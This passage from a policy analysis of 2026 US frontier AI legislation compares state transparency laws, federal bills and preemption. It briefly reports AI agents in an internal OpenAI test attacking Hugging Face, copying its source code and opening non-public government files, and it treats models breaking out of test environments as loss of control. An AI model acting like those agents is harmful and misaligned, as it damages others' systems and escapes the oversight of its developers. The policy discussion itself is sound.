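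But this is better evidence that the information is valuable than that the laws meant to provide it work. None of the four cases is known to have reached the public through SB 53. The public learned about them from a victim, a newspaper, a prime minister and companies that chose to speak. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that after the attack, the lawmakers who had written the California, New York and Illinois transparency laws still had to ask the companies to agree to a voluntary safety pact.

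Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. On this view, California settled for disclosure when it already needed stronger rules, and the delay harmed other people's computer systems.

SB 1047 might not have prevented the attack, and Wiener has an obvious interest in the claim that his vetoed bill would have worked. The bill's ban on unreasonable risk would not have covered tests, and the Hugging Face attack happened during one. Its yearly audits would have begun only in 2026, so an auditor might not have visited OpenAI before May. But its requirements for a safety protocol and a shutdown mechanism would have applied from the start and could have helped.

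It is also unclear whether SB 53 delayed anything stronger. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 a year before he signed SB 53, and there is little sign that he would have accepted a tougher bill in 2025. The veto caused the delay, and without SB 53 California might have had no frontier AI law. It is fairer to blame legislators for defining incidents so narrowly, since a broader definition would have placed little burden on developers and would not have required anyone to settle the larger disputes about AI.

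Wiener's argument is stronger on what disclosure can achieve by itself. OpenAI's staff knew more in late May than any government report would have told officials, and the company still reacted too slowly. In its August report, OpenAI concluded that safeguards already in its commercial products would have identified the agents' actions as unsafe. A rule requiring similar monitoring during internal tests could have stopped or at least shortened the attack, while a reporting duty would have helped only if someone had read the report and persuaded OpenAI to act.

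The incidents also let legislators learn from fairly minor harm. Agents copied source code from Hugging Face and opened non-public Australian government files, but nobody is known to have been hurt. A government that waits for incidents before writing safety rules is relying on the early ones to be this mild.

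## The federal bills of 2026 and the override of state law

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI, despite having many proposals. The main ones are very similar. All would require the largest developers to report serious incidents, and most would also require them to publish safety plans and test results. If people can agree on disclosure without settling the larger disputes about AI, Congress should have found it easy to require. The main obstacle has been preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law.

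### Five proposals and what they share

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes it as a 269-page discussion draft that covered jobs and cybersecurity as well as frontier AI. On 23 July, the two representatives introduced a revised version of its frontier AI provisions as the FRONTIER Act.

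Anthropic published an Advanced AI Framework in June and had pitched a draft bill to members of Congress by mid-October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, by its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026). The most demanding plan is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint that the advocacy group ARI published in August.

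| Proposal | Disclosure | Outside checks | Power to halt a model | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Safety framework, model report, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Licensed private verifiers | None listed | Overrides laws on AI model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Safety framework, model report, incident reports within 72 hours, summaries of risks from internal use | Yearly audit, plus licensed verifiers for the very largest developers | Secretary of Commerce | Overrides rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, with no end date |
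| ARI's blueprint (August) | Safety framework, model report, incident reports, filings on automated research, whistleblower protection | Government examiners, perhaps with private verifiers later | Senior officials, for 72 hours unless they go to court | Federal compliance satisfies equal or weaker state rules |
| OpenAI's call (September) | Incident reports, shared measures of progress towards self-improving AI | Independent assessments | Shared standards for slowing or stopping, with no stated enforcer | States keep legislating until Congress acts |
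| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Safety plan, model report, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Overrides some laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |

Incident reporting is the only disclosure duty that all five proposals specify. Every proposal except OpenAI's also includes safety plans and model reports. OpenAI's asks more vaguely for "meaningful transparency", although the company has supported the three state laws that require both. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protection. The June draft had offered double back pay to employees who suffered retaliation, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

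All five proposals also call for someone outside the company to check its work. Legislators in California and New York had removed audits from their transparency laws only a year earlier, so agreement has grown, but it does not extend to who should have the final say. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* found that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all wanted outside testing. Dario Amodei favours a federal agency that can block a release, Demis Hassabis prefers a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee, and Sam Altman prefers an international forum led by the United States. The same incident reporting form could work under any of these arrangements.

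The proposals differ slightly on which companies to cover. The FRONTIER Act leaves a gap for well-funded laboratories that sell almost nothing, which Anthropic's June framework and ARI's proposal would both close. Anthropic's framework would cover developers of very large models that either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). ARI would ignore revenue and cover anyone who has trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year.

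### What the FRONTIER Act would add to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would fix the worst flaw in the state laws on incident reporting. California, New York and Illinois count the loss of control of a model, or the theft of its weights, as an incident only if someone is hurt. The bill drops that condition and gives developers 72 hours to report. *Congress moves at tech pace* reads "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. The bill does not define the phrase, so a company might disagree, but the Hugging Face attack would have been much harder to leave unreported under it than under the state laws.

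The penalties are also larger. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day, so a report filed 30 days late might cost a developer $30 million, compared with at most $1 million in California.

The bill does less to make the reports useful. A developer would have to give the date of an incident, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Later regulations could add further questions. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill gives officials no money and no power to demand documents. The June draft had authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. That was almost seven times its existing budget of $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

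Under the FRONTIER Act, the reports would instead go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also receive unredacted versions of the documents that companies publish with redactions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* calls this official potentially one of the most important people in the world for regulating frontier AI, but the Secretary of Commerce could appoint anyone to the job without following a particular process. The reporting duty will fail the use test if nobody competent reads the reports, however well the bill defines an incident.

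The bill would require more than disclosure from the very largest developers, roughly five companies. A licensed verifier would report at least every six months on whether their safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Such an adequacy audit would require somebody to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The power to halt a model is also a substantive rule, and the proposals differ most over how quickly a court would get involved. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. ARI's proposal would let senior officials act at once, but their order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. Anthropic's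 draft would require a federal judge in Washington to agree before a model could be halted.

Anthropic has a particular reason to want a judge involved, because the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA. Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, and the FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only one federal officials could use for imminent catastrophic risks. Someone who fears arbitrary government could therefore support a halt power because it would limit the improvised interventions that already happen.

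### Reports on internal use and automated research

The newer proposals would require developers to disclose more about what they do before releasing anything. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send the Under Secretary a confidential quarterly summary of catastrophic risks from internal use. California requires nearly the same thing but lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule on its own. Under the federal bill, the developer would need the Under Secretary's agreement to use a different schedule.

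These summaries deal with risk and need not reveal how much of a company's research AI now does, which ARI wants to know. ARI's blueprint would copy the SEC's reporting system for public companies. A developer would report on the automation of its AI research every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change.

ARI prefers figures that an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power a company devotes to autonomous research and the share of the results that a human reviews. A company's own estimate of how many researchers its AI is worth would only supplement these figures. The filings would be confidential, apart from public summaries on safety and oversight.

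An official can learn more from two of these figures together than from either alone. Suppose that Larkspur, the invented developer, uses 20 percent of its research computing power for autonomous work in March, and its staff review half of the results. By June the autonomous share is 45 percent and staff review only a tenth. If results are proportional to computing power, the share of research that no human checks has risen from 10 percent to about 40 percent in three months. An official who saw only the computing figures would know that the autonomous share had roughly doubled, but not that the unchecked share had roughly quadrupled.

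This information does well on the use test. ARI expects the filings to provide evidence on whether automated research accelerates itself or stalls. That evidence would matter equally to officials who fear runaway progress and to those who think the fear is exaggerated. ARI also argues that time to set up such reports is running out, because human oversight shrinks as automation grows.

The drawbacks are harder to judge. The Institute for Progress recommended against requiring companies to publish such information. Confidential filing would be less likely than publication to spur rivals on, but a leaked filing would be valuable to any competitor. Companies would also need a definition of "autonomous", since an agent that writes code for six hours while an engineer occasionally glances at it could be classified either way. ARI leaves the measurement rules to regulators.

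Support for this kind of disclosure is spreading anyway. Lehane wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening, but wanted governments to develop common ways of measuring progress towards it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since added disclosure and audit requirements on the subject to her revision of the FRONTIER Act.

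### How preemption changes the price

A federal disclosure duty by itself would add little work for large developers, since they already write most of the documents for California. But if the law also cancels state powers, its drawbacks include the loss of every state rule that it removes or prevents.

The June draft could have reduced disclosure by overriding AB 2013, California's law on training data summaries. Trahan's office defended the override by saying that AB 2013 applies to start-ups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies. That is a reasonable objection to the law's scope, but Congress could have answered it by exempting small developers.

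The FRONTIER Act's override is narrower. States would lose the power to write disclosure and audit rules, but they could still enforce general laws, protect minors, and regulate the businesses that use AI. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal incident reports and sue over violations.

It is unclear how much existing state law the bill would override. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations", which might spare laws already in force. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) says the clause is aimed at statutes such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A court would have to reconcile the bill's wording with that stated aim.

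The override would probably also block some of the mildest changes that California officials recommended in November, including the 48-hour deadline for incident reports. It might not block the most drastic one, which would let the state shut down a dangerous model, because a shutdown order is not disclosure, an audit or incident reporting.

The override's timing is also a problem. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the override would take effect immediately, while the market for private verifiers would take years to develop. The same gap could affect simple disclosure, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to create a system for receiving incident reports and developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the reporting system might not exist until late August and the frameworks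 until March 2028. If the state duties had lapsed by then, American officials could know less for several months than they do now. Delaying the override until the federal duties began would solve this with almost no downside.

An example with invented numbers shows how preemption can outweigh the benefits of disclosure. Suppose that a federal law produces information worth 10 units, but state laws already produce 7 of them. Replacing the state laws also saves companies 1 unit of repeated work. The law therefore gains 4 units at first. But if *r* is the chance that a state would otherwise have passed a stronger rule worth 20 units, then:

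expected net value = 4 − 20*r*

With preemption, the law is worth passing only if *r* is below 20 percent. Without preemption, the new information would be worth 3 units whatever the states did later, minus perhaps 0.5 for the extra paperwork. Preemption is therefore the better choice only if *r* is below 7.5 percent.

A free-market critic would object to the assumption that the state's rule is good. If it would do 20 units of harm, blocking it is a benefit and the formula becomes 4 + 20*r. So people cannot agree on whether preemption is harmful until they agree on whether the states would write good rules. That depends on how dangerous AI is and how well governments regulate it, which a disclosure law was supposed to leave open.

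### The case for one national standard

Supporters of preemption want companies to follow the same rules in every state. Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argues that conflicting state requirements are especially expensive for small businesses and could drive some services out of certain states.

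His argument is stronger for AI law in general than for disclosure by frontier developers, because the three state disclosure laws share most of their text and mainly burden large companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the association's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws of every kind. States enacted 131 of these in 2025 alone, so the estimate is almost no help in deciding whether a federal law should override three similar disclosure laws.

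There are better reasons to prefer a federal standard for catastrophic risks. A dangerous model can do harm in every state, and one well-funded office could review confidential reports more expertly than several small offices could. A company would also have fewer people to notify in an emergency. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who opposes broad preemption, accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But Congress could get most of these benefits without overriding state law, by creating a federal office and letting one federal report satisfy similar state duties.

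### The case against the trade

Opponents think states would give up too much in exchange for disclosure. Brad Carson, ARI's president, called preemption in the June draft a "generational mistake" because it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze, which they expected technology companies to "weaponize" in court. Fiefia, who signed the letter, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

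The FRONTIER Act's override is narrower than the draft's but has no end date. A time limit would reduce the drawbacks of overriding state law because Congress would have to review the trade-off, although even a three-year limit could span several generations of models. ARI would instead make its whole proposed federal system expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

States can also legislate when Congress does nothing. SB 53 gave other legislators a working text to copy and improve, and Illinois added the first compulsory audit. If Congress had frozen state law in 2025, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have had much less experience to draw on. A state can also pass a bad law, but other states can then avoid its mistakes.

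Anthropic's position shows how hard it can be to define the terms on which federal law should override state law. Its 2025 proposal did not ask Congress to override state law. In June 2026, it wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", and in October its draft bill proposed to override some of their laws. These positions are consistent if the draft counts as a strong federal law. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A state legislator could therefore fairly conclude that it does not meet Anthropic's condition.

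### Overriding the states without Congress

The Senate has already rejected a deal that would have required states to give up much more. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and senators voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. The vote shows that a long freeze in a budget bill had little support, but it does not show that the Senate would reject a short, narrow override that came with real federal duties.

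President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws with Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that treated laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where they conflicted with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the argument of Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws and the commission has no authority to preempt them.

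Pressure can lead a state to weaken its law even if Butler is right. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department against the original act.

Utah's experience is more relevant to disclosure. Fiefia's bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. It also required child protection plans from some chatbot companies. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February, the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate. The dispute over who should regulate AI therefore affected even a fairly light disclosure bill from a Republican in a Republican state.

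### The White House accord

The administration's alternative is voluntary. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

The accord has the advantage of leaving state law in place, but it creates no legal duty, and the public could not verify many of the promises that companies made to the Biden White House. An external auditor could make the accord more reliable than those promises if the companies let the auditor publish its findings.

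### After the November elections

None of the five proposals has become law. The Great American AI Act remained a discussion draft, and its sponsors moved its core provisions into the FRONTIER Act. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the FRONTIER Act since its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. In November, Baker Botts described Anthropic's bill as an early, private draft. OpenAI and ARI have published recommendations rather than bills.

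Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November, she released a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", under which federal law would displace weaker state rules and leave more protective ones in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. The change would remove most of the drawbacks of preemption, because states could still set stricter rules than Congress.

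Somebody would have to decide which law is more protective, and this would not always be obvious. A state might require reports within 24 hours but only when someone is hurt, while the federal law might allow 72 hours but cover many more incidents. It would help to compare each duty separately and to name an official whose decision companies could rely on.

A floor also gives the industry less of what it wanted, because companies would still have to follow any stricter state law. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The bill may therefore lose its Republican co-author if it takes the form that best protects state authority.

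She will have a friendlier Congress in January. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends, so she or someone else will have to reintroduce it. Democrats can then pass it in the House on their own, but they would need four more votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. If Trump vetoed it, they would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto.

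Keith reports that at a debate in Washington on 1 December, Schruers expected some federal movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. Butler did not expect the president to sign a bill within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive one in that time. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his own bill in the Utah legislature. It died in the state Senate, where he will now serve.
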